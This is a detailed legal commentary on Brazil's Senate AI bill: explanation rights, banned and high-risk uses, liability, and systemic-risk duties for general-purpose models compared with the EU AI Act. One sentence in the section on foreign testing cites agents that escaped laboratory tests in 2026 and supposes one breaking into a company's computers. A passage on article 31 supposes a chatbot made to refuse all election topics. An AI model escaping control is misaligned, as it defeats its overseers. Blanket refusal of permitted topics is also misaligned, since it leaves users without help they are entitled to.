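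Trade secrets limit the right to an explanation. The bill requires "sufficient, adequate and intelligible" information but also respect for commercial and industrial secrecy, and it leaves the details to regulation. Often a company can meet both requirements. If its software rejected a job applicant because it misread the dates on her CV, the company can tell her so without revealing the source code. But the requirements can conflict when the reason for a rejection is the weight the company gives to each factor, because it may keep those weights secret.

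The second limit is the "state of the art", which the bill defines as reasonable and available technical means, based on scientific evidence and established good practice. Companies implement the article 6 rights in light of this standard, but must always take effective and proportionate measures. The limit is sensible for simple systems, where it prevents impossible demands, but more worrying for large language models, because even their developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. A company could argue that it owes less explanation because it chose a less explainable system. The duty to take effective measures is the best answer to that argument, but the bill does not define what counts as effective when nobody can reconstruct the reasons for an answer.

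### The prohibited uses

Article 13 bans the development, implementation and use of systems in the top tier, excessive risk. Four of the bans cover systems meant to induce people to behave in ways that harm themselves or others, exploit people's vulnerabilities to the same end, predict crimes or other infractions from someone's traits or past behaviour, or enable or facilitate the creation of child sexual abuse material. The article also bans autonomous weapons, real-time biometric identification at a distance in public spaces, and universal scoring by public authorities that decides access to services in an illegitimate or disproportionate way.

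The purpose requirement could make the bans harder to apply to chatbots. Zanatta and Rielli (2024), in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil*, read the article as forbidding the distribution of language models that play characters and encourage harmful behaviour, citing a 14-year-old American who died after compulsive use of such a chatbot. But a company could reply that it built its chatbot to entertain. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities is a more promising basis for a case involving a child because it mentions the "effect" of inducing behaviour as well as the aim, but the article's opening words about purpose apply to it too. Developers must also take measures to stop others from using their systems for banned purposes, and this duty could apply to general-purpose models.

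Two of the bans are narrower than they look. The bill does not apply to systems developed and used exclusively for national defence, so the weapons ban would mainly affect the police and private parties. And the ban on biometric identification has four exceptions:

- gathering evidence in a criminal case, with prior authorisation from a judge and only if no other means of proof is available;
- searching for victims or missing people, or responding to a serious and imminent threat to life;
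- catching people in the act of crimes that carry more than two years in prison;
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants and other court-ordered restrictions.

A camera system has to compare every passer-by with the list of wanted people to find those with arrest warrants, so the last exception permits much of the mass scanning that the ban is supposed to stop. The jurists' draft was stricter. It allowed continuous biometric identification for public security only where a specific federal law provided for it and a judge authorised it in connection with an individual prosecution. This amounted to a moratorium until Congress passed such a law.

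### The high-risk list

Article 14 lists twelve areas of use. Some apply without further conditions, while others cover a system only if it decides the outcome or creates a significant danger.

| Use | Condition or exclusion |
|---|---|
| Safety devices in critical infrastructure | Relevant risk to people and of unlawful or abusive interruption of essential services; the system must be decisive |
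| Selecting, assessing and monitoring students | The system must be a determining factor in admission, or the assessment decisive for academic progress; monitoring only for security is excluded |
| Recruiting, evaluating, promoting and dismissing workers | None |
| Access to essential private and public services, including welfare | None |
| Ranking emergency calls and other essential public services | None |
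| Helping judicial authorities to establish facts and apply the law | Risk to individual freedoms and the democratic rule of law; administrative tasks are excluded |
| Autonomous vehicles in public spaces | Relevant risk to people's physical integrity |
| Medical diagnosis and procedures | Relevant risk to physical and mental integrity |
| Police searches of large datasets for patterns and behavioural profiles | None |
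| Administrative investigations that weigh evidence or predict offences by profiling | None |
| Emotion recognition from biometric data | Systems that only confirm a person's identity are excluded |
| Deciding who may enter the country | None |

A use on the list is not high risk if the AI system is an intermediary technology that neither influences nor determines the result, or if it performs a narrow procedural task. A tool that converts scanned forms into text therefore does not carry the same duties as one that rejects applications. A "determining factor" condition excludes more uses. A university that gives an AI score a 30% weight in admissions can argue that the score influences the result without determining it. If that argument succeeds, the applicants would have no right to an explanation under the bill.

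The jurists' list had fewer conditions and more entries. It included credit scoring, which the Senate removed. The Recife applicant could still argue that a loan is an essential private service, but the jurists had listed credit separately from essential services. This suggests that they did not think the entry on services covered it. The Senate also replaced a general entry for biometric identification with the one on emotion recognition. As a result, if the police ran a stored photograph through facial recognition software after a crime, the system might not count as high-risk, and the ban on real-time identification would not apply. Zanatta and Rielli note that public authorities must at least carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before using biometrics to identify people.

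### Who can change the list

Under article 15, the SIA, the system of regulators under the ANPD, can add uses to the high-risk list. It must consider how likely and severe the harm is, and rely on at least one listed criterion, such as whether people can reverse the harm, whether the system affects a vulnerable group, or how hard the system is to explain and audit. Gomes defends the open list partly on competition grounds, arguing that companies in unlisted sectors would otherwise gain an unfair advantage from equally risky systems.

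On 5 December the committee deleted a criterion about risks to information integrity, free expression and the democratic process. Brasil de Fato reports that the opposition leader, Marcos Rogério, had argued that such passages endangered freedom of expression.

Adding a use to the high-risk list takes time. Article 16 requires public participation and a regulatory impact analysis, and regulators must also hear from the affected industries and provide a transition period. These steps protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but people harmed by a new kind of system would have to wait for their article 6 rights until the process was complete.

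Sector regulators can also list uses within the areas in article 14 that do not count as high risk, and their rules prevail on technical matters in their own markets. A health regulator could, for example, decide that a certain kind of diagnostic software is not high risk, which would relieve hospitals of documentation but also remove patients' right to an explanation under the bill. The SIA has no power under article 15 to add prohibited uses, whereas the jurists' draft would have let the authority update the lists of both high-risk and prohibited uses.

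### Two assessments, one of them optional

The jurists' draft required providers to carry out a preliminary assessment of every system's risk tier before release, and to keep a record even if they concluded that the system was not high risk. Article 12 of the Senate text provides only that companies "may" carry one out. Gomes acknowledges that the assessment went from a compulsory procedure to a good practice, in the name of economic freedom. General-purpose and generative systems have a separate rule.

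Companies still have reasons to do the check. It can count in their favour if a regulator later penalises them, and it may earn them priority in conformity assessments. A sector regulator can demand it, and the ANPD can reclassify a system after hearing the company. A listed use stays in the high-risk tier even if the company skips the check. But a regulator has to know that a system exists before it can ask about it, and the compulsory record would have preserved a company's reasons for choosing a lower tier. Without that record, outsiders can't tell whether the company considered the question carefully or not at all.

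The algorithmic impact assessment remains compulsory for high-risk systems. In the committee's final version, as Zanatta and Rielli describe it, whoever develops or deploys a system must complete the assessment before the system goes on the market or into use, and each company's share of the work depends on its role. Companies can choose their own method, but they must at least weigh the risks and benefits for fundamental rights, set out measures against harm and judge how well those measures work. The conclusions are public, subject to trade secret protection and later regulation.

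The jurists' version, available in English in AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), was stricter. It required functionally independent assessors, and public participation whenever a company updated the assessment. The assessors also had to consider incomplete or speculative evidence if a system could cause irreversible harm. The authority would have received every assessment of a high-risk system, while the Senate text leaves regulation to decide when companies must share theirs. Gomes accepted several amendments to remove requirements he considered excessive. Some of those requirements probably were excessive, since independent assessors are expensive for a small firm. The weaker rule on sharing is harder to justify, because sending a finished document to a regulator costs very little.

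### Liability and the burden of proof

Under the jurists' draft, a provider or operator of a high-risk or excessive-risk system was strictly liable for damage, to the extent that it contributed to the damage. The victim had to prove the damage and its cause, but not that anyone was careless. For other systems the draft presumed fault, so the provider or operator had to prove that it had acted properly. Providers and operators could escape liability by showing that they had not put the system into circulation, used it or profited from it, or that the damage was caused entirely by the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable event.

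The Senate text instead leaves liability to existing law. The consumer code, which generally imposes strict liability, governs harm to consumers. The Civil Code and special laws govern other cases, and the court chooses between fault-based and strict liability by considering the system's autonomy and risk and the kind of company or body involved. The Civil Code already imposes strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, so a court could still hold a high-risk system to that standard. But the victim has to argue for it, and judges may reach different conclusions.

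The victim bears the burden of proof at first, but the judge must reverse it if the victim is in a weak position to prove the case or if the way the system works makes proof excessively difficult. This helps people facing opaque systems and clearly improves on the 2021 bill of principles, which offered the rejected job applicant no such help. But the Senate's rule requires the victim to persuade a judge first, while the jurists' presumption applied from the start of the case.

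### A city cuts off welfare payments

Suppose a city buys software that checks welfare recipients against payroll, property and vehicle records, and stops payments to people who seem to have too much income. The software matches a woman to the records of a namesake who owns two cars, and her monthly payment stops.

The system is high risk, because article 14 expressly covers reducing or revoking essential public services and does not require the software to be the determining factor. Having an official approve every cancellation would not exempt it. The general exclusion applies only if the software has no influence on the result, and the software clearly influences an official who approves its list of flagged names. The city's better argument is that matching records is a narrow procedural task. A court should reject this too, because a match here ends someone's income, but the bill does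 not define the phrase.

If the software also scored recipients on how likely they were to commit fraud, the city might be breaking the law by using it. Article 13 bans systems that predict infractions from people's traits or past behaviour. But article 14 lists profiling to predict infractions in administrative investigations as high risk, which means it is allowed. The bill does not explain how the two clauses fit together, so the city would rely on article 14 if recipients objected under article 13.

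As the deployer, the city must complete an impact assessment before it starts using the system. Under article 18 it must also keep documentation, test the system's reliability, check the results for discrimination, act against bias and record how much humans supervise the system. The supplier must test the software, log how it operates and give the city the information it needs. If the city had instead adapted a general-purpose model to do the job, it might have to meet the developer's duties itself, because article 18 treats a deployer that changes a system's purpose as a developer.

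The woman can first ask the city for an explanation. It should identify the vehicle record that caused the cancellation, and the city can't withhold that to protect the supplier's trade secrets. She can then contest the decision and have a human review it. An official who compares the two people's taxpayer numbers should find the mistake in minutes. According to Zanatta and Rielli, public bodies that use AI must also give citizens access to databases and let them transfer their data, which would help her prove that the cars aren't hers.

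Her main difficulty is time. The jurists' draft gave the city 15 days to explain, extendable once by another 15. The Senate text requires an answer within a "reasonable" time and leaves the deadline to the ANPD. The rights chapter does not oblige the city to keep paying her during the review.

It is also unclear which regulator she should complain to. The bill defines sector authorities as federal bodies that regulate specific economic or governmental activities, and the ANPD covers economic activities that have no regulator of their own. A city's welfare programme does not clearly belong to either category, so a court may be her best option. A public defender can represent her for free and request an urgent order to resume the payments. If the software has mixed up hundreds of people, the defender's office can sue on behalf of them all.

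She can claim damages from the city without proving fault, because article 37 of the constitution makes public bodies strictly liable for harm their agents cause. The Senate's changes to the liability rules therefore make little difference to this claim, but they matter more if she sues the supplier. The jurists' draft would have made the supplier strictly liable for its part in the harm. Under the Senate text, she would have to persuade a judge either to apply strict liability or to reverse the burden of proof.

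### Did the rights survive?

Two accounts of the bill seem to conflict. Smart (2025) argues in *Analyzing a Charter of Rights and Institutions to Tackle Surveillance Capitalism* that the Senate weakened direct entitlements or merged them into general compliance obligations. Zanatta and Rielli, writing for Data Privacy Brasil days before the Senate vote, report that the rights chapter "was not altered in this final stage".

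Zanatta and Rielli compare the committee's December text with the version from the end of November, and they are right about what changed between them. Smart is writing about all the changes from the jurists' draft to the Senate text, so testing his claim requires comparing those two versions.

| Subject | Jurists' draft | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Before use, with details of automated decisions, the system's purpose, its operators, the data and the safeguards (art. 7) | About interactions with AI, including their automated nature (art. 5) |
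| Explanation | For anyone affected; five listed elements; 15 days, extendable once (art. 8) | High-risk systems only; content left to regulation; reasonable time (arts. 6 and 7) |
| Contest and review | Results with relevant legal effects or a significant impact on the person (art. 9) | High-risk systems only (art. 6) |
| Human review | Same threshold; exempt only if provably impossible (art. 10) | High-risk systems only; depends on context, risk and the state of the art (art. 6) |
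| Irreversible or life-threatening decisions | A human must take part and make the final decision (art. 11) | Human oversight, unless impossible or disproportionately difficult (art. 8) |
| Indirect discrimination | A neutral rule that disadvantages people, unless it has a reasonable and legitimate justification (art. 4) | A neutral rule that disadvantages people, provided that it is abusive or unlawful (art. 4) |
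| Who holds the rights | Persons (art. 5) | Persons and groups (art. 5) |

Smart is right that the Senate weakened the rights. The greatest loss is that the rights to explanation, contest and review now depend on the risk tier, as the right to an explanation does under Article 86 of the EU AI Act. Under the jurists' draft, the Recife applicant could have demanded an explanation whatever tier her bank's system was in. Under the Senate text, she can demand one only if credit counts as an essential service or a regulator adds it to the list. Otherwise, she keeps her current rights under Article 20 of the LGPD.

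The new definition of indirect discrimination also weakens protection, though less visibly. The jurists' wording left it to the company to justify a rule that disadvantages a group. Under the Senate's wording, the group must apparently show that the rule was abusive or unlawful, which is much harder for people who cannot see how the system works.

His claim that rights became compliance obligations is true mainly of human involvement in decisions. The jurists' draft gave people a right to "human determination and participation". The Senate text gives them a review after the decision and places a duty of oversight on companies, using wording from the governance chapter of the jurists' draft. People can still enforce the other article 6 rights in court, so the Senate text keeps individual rights alongside the procedures for companies.

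Smart's evidence is also weaker than his conclusion. He analysed bills as their sponsors introduced them, without following later changes, and did not compare the two versions clause by clause. He cites articles 10 and 11 for the rights to know about AI and to contest its decisions, but those rights are in other articles in both versions. He also presents the exception for non-commercial personal use as an addition, although the jurists had already excluded non-professional personal use from their definition of an operator.

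The Senate strengthened some protections that Smart's account leaves out. Groups can now hold rights in their own name. The ban on predicting crimes from personal traits covers systems that the jurists would have classed only as high risk, and the prohibitions now apply to development as well as use. These changes mostly help people by keeping certain systems off the market, and do little for someone who wants to know the reason for a decision already made about them.

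The Chamber could restore most of the lost protections with one amendment, which would move the rights in article 6 into article 5 and keep the jurists' condition that the rights to contest and review apply only when a decision significantly affects the person. The bank would then have to explain its refusal without the applicant first having to prove that the bank's software was high risk.

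## Brazil's Senate text: the rules for general-purpose and generative systems

The Senate text has a short separate section on general-purpose and generative systems because general-purpose models fit no single entry on the high-risk list. Most of the section's duties apply only to developers whose systems carry "systemic risk".

Almost all of these rules were new in 2024. The jurists' draft, in AGORA's English text, has one clause on general-purpose systems, which requires providers to include the intended purposes in their preliminary assessment. The draft also lists preventing "systemic risks" as a principle for all AI, but doesn't define the term. Senators removed the term from the principles and made it a legal category for general-purpose and generative systems.

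In Gomes's version of 3 December 2024, the rules for general-purpose and generative systems are in articles 29 to 33. The committee deleted article 31 two days later. According to Senado Federal's record of the bill, the full Senate then rejected every amendment that its sponsor had not withdrawn, so the other four articles passed as the committee had left them.

### What counts as general-purpose, generative and systemic

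Article 4 defines a general-purpose system as one based on a model trained on large-scale databases and able to do a wide variety of tasks, including some it wasn't specifically trained for. It defines generative AI as a model intended to generate or significantly modify text, images, audio, video or software code. Most chatbots meet both definitions, but a tool that only makes pictures is generative without being general-purpose.

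The difference matters because article 4 defines systemic risk as the potential adverse effects of a "general-purpose and generative" system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Read literally, the definition covers only systems that are both. The legal information service DataGuidance keeps that meaning by translating the phrase as "general-purpose, generative AI systems", while Zanatta and Rielli write "general-purpose or generative". Zanatta and Rielli's version fits the bill's history better, since senators deliberately extended the duties from general-purpose systems to generative ones. But the developer of an image generator could use the literal wording to argue that it has none of these duties.

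Unlike the EU's definition, the Brazilian one mentions only harm to fundamental rights. This is broader than it sounds, because Brazil's constitution protects life, security and property as individual rights, and health, education and work as social rights. A model that helped someone poison a reservoir would clearly affect the rights to life and health. A model that put many people out of work might also affect a social right, whereas the European Commission does not include job losses among the main systemic risks it names.

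The Brazilian definition also leaves out the EU's conditions about capability and scale. A small image generator, much less capable than frontier models, could therefore qualify if teenagers use it to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. A frontier model would probably qualify too, but the reason would be its foreseeable effects on people's rights.

### Who decides that a model has systemic risk

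The Senate text borrows the term that the EU attaches to a capability trigger, but it contains no computation threshold, capability test or minimum number of users. Data Privacy Brasil's September 2025 submission to the Chamber quotes the same definition from the text then before deputies. The organisation proposed several new definitions, mostly on data governance, but did not propose changing this one.

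Article 29 requires the developer of a general-purpose or generative system to make a preliminary assessment of its expected levels of risk, including any potential systemic risk. For other systems this assessment is voluntary. The developer must consider the uses it can reasonably expect and the criteria for high risk. Gomes's version mistakenly cites "Section I" of the governance chapter for those criteria, but that section contains only general provisions. A court would probably disregard the wrong section number and rely on the words "High Risk" beside it.

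The duties in article 30, the main list, do not apply to a developer that finds no systemic risk. Developers therefore have an obvious reason to find none, and the rules on general-purpose systems do not require them to send the assessment to anyone. A sector regulator can request it under article 12. That article also lets the ANPD reclassify a system after hearing the company, but only refers to the criteria in its own chapter, which covers excessive and high risk. A developer could therefore argue that the ANPD has no power to impose the systemic-risk label. The ANPD would have a stronger basis in article 47, which gives it full powers to make and enforce rules for economic activities that have no regulator of their own.

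Unlike a computation threshold, a definition based on effects does not go out of date. But a developer can count operations before releasing a model, and a regulator can check the count, whereas two honest lawyers could disagree about whether a potential effect on rights is significant. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP would also mostly cover large foreign laboratories, while the Senate's wording can cover a start-up in Campinas, even though the bill's drafters wanted to protect small Brazilian firms.

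Article 33 lets the ANPD simplify or waive the duties according to the risk involved and the state of the art. The ANPD could waive article 30 for models below a certain level of capability, which would create a threshold by regulation. That would spare the start-up, but it would not settle which of the remaining models have systemic risk.

### The developer's duties

Developers of general-purpose and generative systems have two duties whether or not there is systemic risk. The first is the preliminary assessment, together with the relevant documentation on the system's development. The second, in article 32, applies to developers who let other companies build services on their models, for instance through an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). These developers must cooperate with those companies for as long as they provide and support the service, so that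 the companies can reduce risks and respect the rights in the bill. If the bank in Recife runs its loan tool on a foreign model and has to explain a refusal, it has grounds under article 32 to ask the laboratory for help. Gomes limited the duty on 3 December by adding that each developer cooperates "to the extent of its participation".

The rest apply only to systems with systemic risk. Before making such a system available commercially, the developer must meet seven requirements in article 30:

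- describe the model;
- document the tests and analyses it carried out to identify and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, "as appropriate and technically feasible";
- document the risks that remain after development and that it cannot mitigate;
- use only datasets that it collected and processed lawfully, with proper data governance;
- publish a summary of the training data;
- design the system, following the applicable standards, to reduce energy use, resource use and waste;
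- write technical documentation and intelligible instructions for the companies that will build on, distribute or use the system.

The requirements apply whether the developer offers the model on its own, builds it into a product, sells it as a service or releases it under a free and open-source licence. Developers can draw up or join codes of good practice to show that they comply, and the ANPD approves codes of conduct for general-purpose systems.

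Most of these requirements concern records. A developer must document the risks it could not remove, but article 30 sets no level of remaining risk above which the developer must hold the model back. A developer could document that its model still gives dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of fifty, and then release it. The closest thing to a limit is article 17, which requires all AI companies to guarantee the *segurança* of their systems, a word that means both safety and security. But article 17 leaves the details to regulation, so it is not yet clear what it would forbid.

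Article 30 is also hard to apply to open models. It applies before a release "for commercial purposes", yet it also covers free licences. These provisions are consistent if a company gives its model away to attract paying customers. But a university that publishes model weights for other researchers could say that it has no commercial purpose, even though anyone can then download the weights and sell a service based on them.

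The duties can also pass to the developer's customers, because article 18 treats a company that substantially modifies a system as a developer. A Brazilian firm that retrains a foreign frontier model on court judgments might therefore have to document the model's tests and summarise its training data, although the firm ran none of the tests and has never seen most of the data. Under article 32, the firm could ask the original laboratory for the information. The regulator should limit the firm's duties to its own changes, as article 33 permits.

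Classifying a system as a systemic risk gives individuals no new rights, because the article 6 rights depend on the system being high-risk. However, article 11 lets people go to court to enforce the "interests" that the law provides for, as well as their rights. A consumer association might use it to sue a laboratory that published no training data summary. A risk-based duty would then be enforced through a rights-based remedy, and the association would not have to wait for the ANPD to act.

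### How amendments 14 to 16 changed the duties

Senator Alessandro Vieira proposed amendments 14, 15 and 16. Amendment 14 extended article 30 to cover generative systems as well as general-purpose ones. Gomes accepted amendments 15 and 16 in part, and in response he spelled out what API stands for and added the requirement for technical documentation and intelligible instructions. Companies that build on a model gained most from these changes, since without instructions they would have to discover its weaknesses themselves.

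According to Senado Federal's record, Gomes's votes of July and November 2024 listed amendments 15 and 16 as accepted in full but did not list amendment 14 as accepted. On 3 December he listed 14 as accepted and the other two as partly accepted. He called this a material correction, meaning that the text already reflected amendments his earlier votes had omitted.

Other senators proposed amendments 163, 164, 184 and 198, which would have confined the duties to systems classified as high risk. Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), the transcript of the committee's final meeting, records that Gomes rejected all four on the grounds that the text already made clear that the duties concerned systems with systemic risk. That is true of article 30 but not of articles 29 and 32. The amendments would have seriously weakened the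 duties, because whether a system is high risk depends on how it is used. A laboratory that sold access to a model for any lawful purpose could have argued that the duties did not apply to it because it had not itself put the model to a high-risk use.

Gomes also put off rules for "interactive AI", which Senator Nelsinho Trad had proposed in amendment 149. Gomes said the subject needed wider discussion because the technology was changing so fast. He added article 78, which would have the SIA periodically study whether the law needs updating. The studies are only advisory, so Congress would still have to pass any change that the regulators cannot make themselves.

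### The deleted article 31

Article 31 would have applied to every developer of a generative system, whether or not the system posed systemic risk. Before releasing a system commercially, the developer would have had to adopt measures to identify, analyse and mitigate reasonably foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, the environment, information integrity, freedom of expression and access to information. The SIA's members could have demanded evidence of those measures during an administrative proceeding.

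The opposition senator Marcos Rogério asked for the removal of article 31 in amendment 153. On 3 December Gomes kept the article and defended information integrity as a concept that the United Nations, UNESCO and the G20 had discussed at length. On 5 December he agreed to remove it. According to Senado Federal's transcript, his reason was that the article linked generative AI to information integrity, free expression and access to information, and that nobody should ever be able to use the law against freedom of expression.

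If a regulator can ask a company how its chatbot protects information integrity, the company may decide that the safest chatbot is one that refuses to discuss elections. But this concern applies to only three of the five subjects, so Gomes could have removed those three and kept the duty to mitigate risks to fundamental rights and the environment.

The loss of the word "mitigate" matters most for frontier systems. Article 30 requires documents about risks, and article 32 requires cooperation so that others can mitigate them. Without article 31, the rules on general-purpose and generative systems no longer explicitly require developers to reduce the risks they find. Article 31 had also covered generative systems without systemic risk, so a developer could not have avoided the duty by giving itself a favourable assessment.

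Gomes was not consistent about this. Amendment 154 would have removed serious violations of information integrity and the democratic process from the rules on incident reports. He rejected it because those rules only concern communication with the authorities. A developer may therefore have to report that its system seriously disrupted an election, although no article expressly requires it to look for that danger before release.

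Data Privacy Brasil told deputies in 2025 that the bill still lacked specific tools against AI-made disinformation, including mandatory labelling of AI-modified content, integrity and audit mechanisms, and public programmes to teach people how to spot manipulation. Article 19 partly covers labelling. It requires systems that generate synthetic content to include an identifier that lets others verify the content's origin, but an identifier that only software can read would not warn someone watching a fake video.

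### What the law leaves alone before release

Article 1 exempts research, testing and development of AI systems, applications or models from the law until the developer places them on the market or puts them into service. Consumer, data protection, environmental and copyright law still apply to this work, and testing "in real conditions" must comply with the AI law. Gomes called the exemption broad when he rejected amendment 174, which would have widened it.

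The law therefore does not cover training runs of any size, or tests that a laboratory conducts on its own premises. If those tests show that a model can do something dangerous and the laboratory shelves it, the laboratory does not have to report the finding to Brazil or protect the stored weights. If it releases the model, article 30 applies, and the laboratory must have records of work that the law did not cover when the work was done.

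The exemption also weakens the bans on excessive-risk systems. Article 13 forbids developing certain systems as well as using them, but article 1 exempts all development before release from the law. The ban on development therefore covers little more than tests in real conditions and further work on systems already in use. A court might hold that the specific ban prevails over the general exemption, but the bill does not say so, and the penalties are severe enough that a company would contest the point.

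The bill is less clear about internal use, such as when a laboratory uses an unreleased model for months to write its own software. Article 4 defines placing a system on the market as first making it available to users, whether free or paid, but the bill does not define "putting into service". The laboratory could be a deployer that has put the model into service, because it uses the model for its own benefit, or its work could still be research and development. The bill's definition of a developer supports the second reading, since it covers those who build systems to sell or to apply in a service they provide. The answer may depend on the task. Using the model to improve training code looks like research, but a laboratory that lets it choose which employees to promote looks like a deployer.

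The question may not arise for a foreign laboratory, because Article 1 describes the law as governing AI systems "in Brazil" and a regulator would struggle to apply it to an office in California. A test abroad can still affect Brazil, as it would have if one of the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests in the summer of 2026 had broken into a Brazilian company. The laboratory would say that it had planned a closed test, and a regulator could answer that conditions are real once an agent is working on someone else's computers. The regulator's reading suits the purpose of the clause, but "testing in real conditions" more naturally describes something the tester meant to do.

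### Can the bans limit what a model is able to do?

If the bill has no capability trigger, its prohibitions might serve some of the same purpose. Zanatta and Rielli say, for example, that the bill would forbid a company to market a mobile app that helps young people make harmful substances at home, such as drugs from household cleaning products. They contrast the app with experimental uses of AI in science, such as developing antibiotics.

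Article 13 bans systems meant to induce harmful behaviour, so it covers the example of an app that advertises recipes for home-made drugs to teenagers. The advertising makes that purpose hard to deny.

The result changes if the teenager asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question. Its developer can deny any harmful purpose, and a system probably does not induce someone to do what they have already decided to do. The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might apply when a child is coaxed into experimenting, but probably not when an adult asks for instructions. The same model may also help a chemist look for antibiotics. A purpose test works well enough for separate products built for these two uses, but it cannot separate harmful from useful knowledge within one model.

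The developers' duty to take measures against banned uses comes closer to limiting capability. If the makers of the drug app build it on a foreign laboratory's model, they break the ban, and the laboratory has to show that it took measures against such uses. It could point to terms of service that forbid them, training that makes the model refuse, and checks on customers' accounts. The duty applies to developers of all AI systems, whether or not anyone has found systemic risk.

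The duty has two weaknesses. First, the bill sets no standard for the measures, so a laboratory whose filters fail half the time could still say it had adopted measures. Second, the duty covers only the uses listed in article 13. Apart from autonomous weapons, that list contains no general ban on using AI to make weapons or attack computer systems. Someone who already intends to hurt others and asks a model for technical help is probably committing a crime, but is not clearly using the model in a way that article 13 prohibits.

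The bans can therefore restrict what a company may sell and require a laboratory to police some of its customers, but they do not make a model unlawful because of what it can do. Congress could change that by requiring developers to prevent serious foreseeable misuse of any kind, a duty close to the one in article 31.

### The duties beside those of the EU

The Senate text includes many of the duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act, but it distributes them differently and omits several.

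| Subject | EU AI Act | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Which models carry the heavier duties | Models with high-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP; the Commission can designate others | Systems with potentially significant effects on fundamental rights, as the developer first assesses them |
| Evaluation | State-of-the-art model evaluation, for systemic risk | Preliminary assessment for every model; documented tests for systemic risk, where appropriate and feasible |
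| Adversarial testing | Required for systemic risk | Not mentioned |
| Mitigation | Providers assess and mitigate systemic risks | Developers document how they tested for risks and which ones remain |
| Incident reports | To the AI Office without undue delay, for systemic risk | From any AI company to its sector authority, after the authority sets a deadline and criteria |
| Security of model weights | Cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, for systemic risk | A general duty of safety and security; no mention of weights |
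| Notice to the regulator | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing that the model will meet it | None |
| Training data summary | Every provider | Systemic risk only, plus a summary of protected works from any developer that uses them |
| Help for companies that build on the model | Information and documentation from every provider, with an exception for open models without systemic risk | Cooperation from every developer that offers an API; full instructions for systemic risk |
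| Energy | Providers document consumption | Developers design systems to reduce consumption, for systemic risk |

The missing adversarial testing may matter less than it seems, because Article 30 calls for tests that identify reasonably foreseeable risks. A developer that never tried to make its model misbehave would struggle to claim that it had looked for those risks. But the words "appropriate and technically feasible" give the developer a defence, and the ANPD would have to argue the point for each model.

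A more serious omission is the lack of any requirement to notify the regulator. Under the European rule, developers must tell the Commission about a forthcoming advanced model early enough for it to ask questions. Under the Senate text, the ANPD would learn of a new model from the press, at the same time as the public. A notification rule would also add very little work, since a laboratory that already notifies the Commission could send the same letter to the ANPD.

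The bill doesn't mention model weights, but its general duty of security could cover them, as could Brazil's other cybersecurity rules, which article 43 keeps in force. The theft of weights stored on servers in another country could harm Brazilians badly, but the ANPD has no practical way to inspect the facility.

Brazil's text requires more than EU law on a few points. Its incident rule applies to AI companies in general, not only to those with a few advanced models. It covers serious damage to property and the environment, as well as violations of fundamental rights and the democratic process. But companies have no obligations under it until the sector authority sets the deadline and the criteria for a serious incident. The energy duty is also meant to change how systems are designed, while the European rule requires companies to provide a figure for energy use.

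### A foreign laboratory releases a model through an API

Suppose the Senate text is in force and the ANPD has issued the necessary regulations. A San Francisco laboratory plans to offer its newest model to Brazilian companies through an API, and nobody in Brazil will receive the weights. The model writes text and code and can carry out long tasks on its own.

While the laboratory trains the model and tests it internally, it has no obligations under the bill, though Brazilian data protection and copyright law may already apply to some of the training data. If the laboratory gives a few Brazilian firms early access a month before the launch, it might call this testing, but the bill would apply at least to the test because the firms would be using the model for real work. The ANPD could also say that the laboratory has already placed the model on the market, because article 4 counts the first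 availability to users even when they pay nothing. A careful laboratory would therefore complete its paperwork before it opened the early-access programme.

The laboratory would begin with the preliminary assessment. It could not easily deny that the model could significantly affect fundamental rights, since companies will foreseeably use it for hiring, medical questions and public services. The laboratory would then have to describe the model, document its tests and the remaining risks, check that its data were lawful, and write instructions for its customers. If it sells the model in Europe, it would already have most of these documents, but the analysis of effects on Brazilians' rights would be new. A test suite written in English by people in California would be a weak basis for that analysis.

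The better reading of article 14 is that each customer's use determines whether a model is high risk, because the article refers to systems that someone "employs" for a listed purpose. A customer that uses the model to screen job applicants would have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment. The laboratory would not have to do so merely because it has such customers, although the ANPD could try to order an assessment under article 12.

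The laboratory can release the model without getting permission or notifying anyone. By the release date, it must have published the summary of its training data and, if it used protected works, the summary of those too. It must also have instructions ready for customers and measures in place against the banned uses. The text and images that the model generates must carry an identifier, so far as the state of the art allows. People who deal with the model are entitled to know that it is a machine, and in practice telling them is mostly up to the customers whose apps they use.

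After the release, the laboratory must cooperate with its customers for as long as it supports the service. If the model causes a serious incident, the laboratory must report it within the set deadline, presumably to the ANPD, which can order the laboratory to reverse or reduce the effects. Article 25 is stricter and requires AI companies to report immediately when they learn of an unexpected and relevant risk to people's rights. This rule is worded generally, but it appears in the article on impact assessments for high-risk systems, and the laboratory would argue that it applies only to those systems. If the laboratory breaks the rules, the ANPD can fine it or suspend the supply of the model in Brazil.

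Three months later, the laboratory updates the model so that it can work unsupervised for days and operate a customer's computers. The API and the product name stay the same. The bill requires companies to keep impact assessments for high-risk systems up to date, but articles 29 and 30 cover only the time before a system reaches the market and do not specify when an updated model counts as a new one. The laboratory could argue that its original documents are enough. The ANPD could close this gap by requiring a new assessment after a significant gain in capability. It would then have to decide how to measure capability, which the Senate avoided doing in its text.

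## Brazil's existing data and consumer law applied to general-purpose models

A foreign laboratory that released a new model in Brazil today would have to follow the data protection law (LGPD), the consumer code and the Marco Civil, a 2014 statute on internet use, but not the Senate's general AI bill, which is stalled in the Chamber. Brazilian authorities have used these existing laws against two companies with general-purpose models. In 2024 the data protection authority (ANPD) stopped Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. In 2026 it joined prosecutors and consumer officials in a case against X, whose chatbot Grok was making sexual images of real people.

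### Meta's training data

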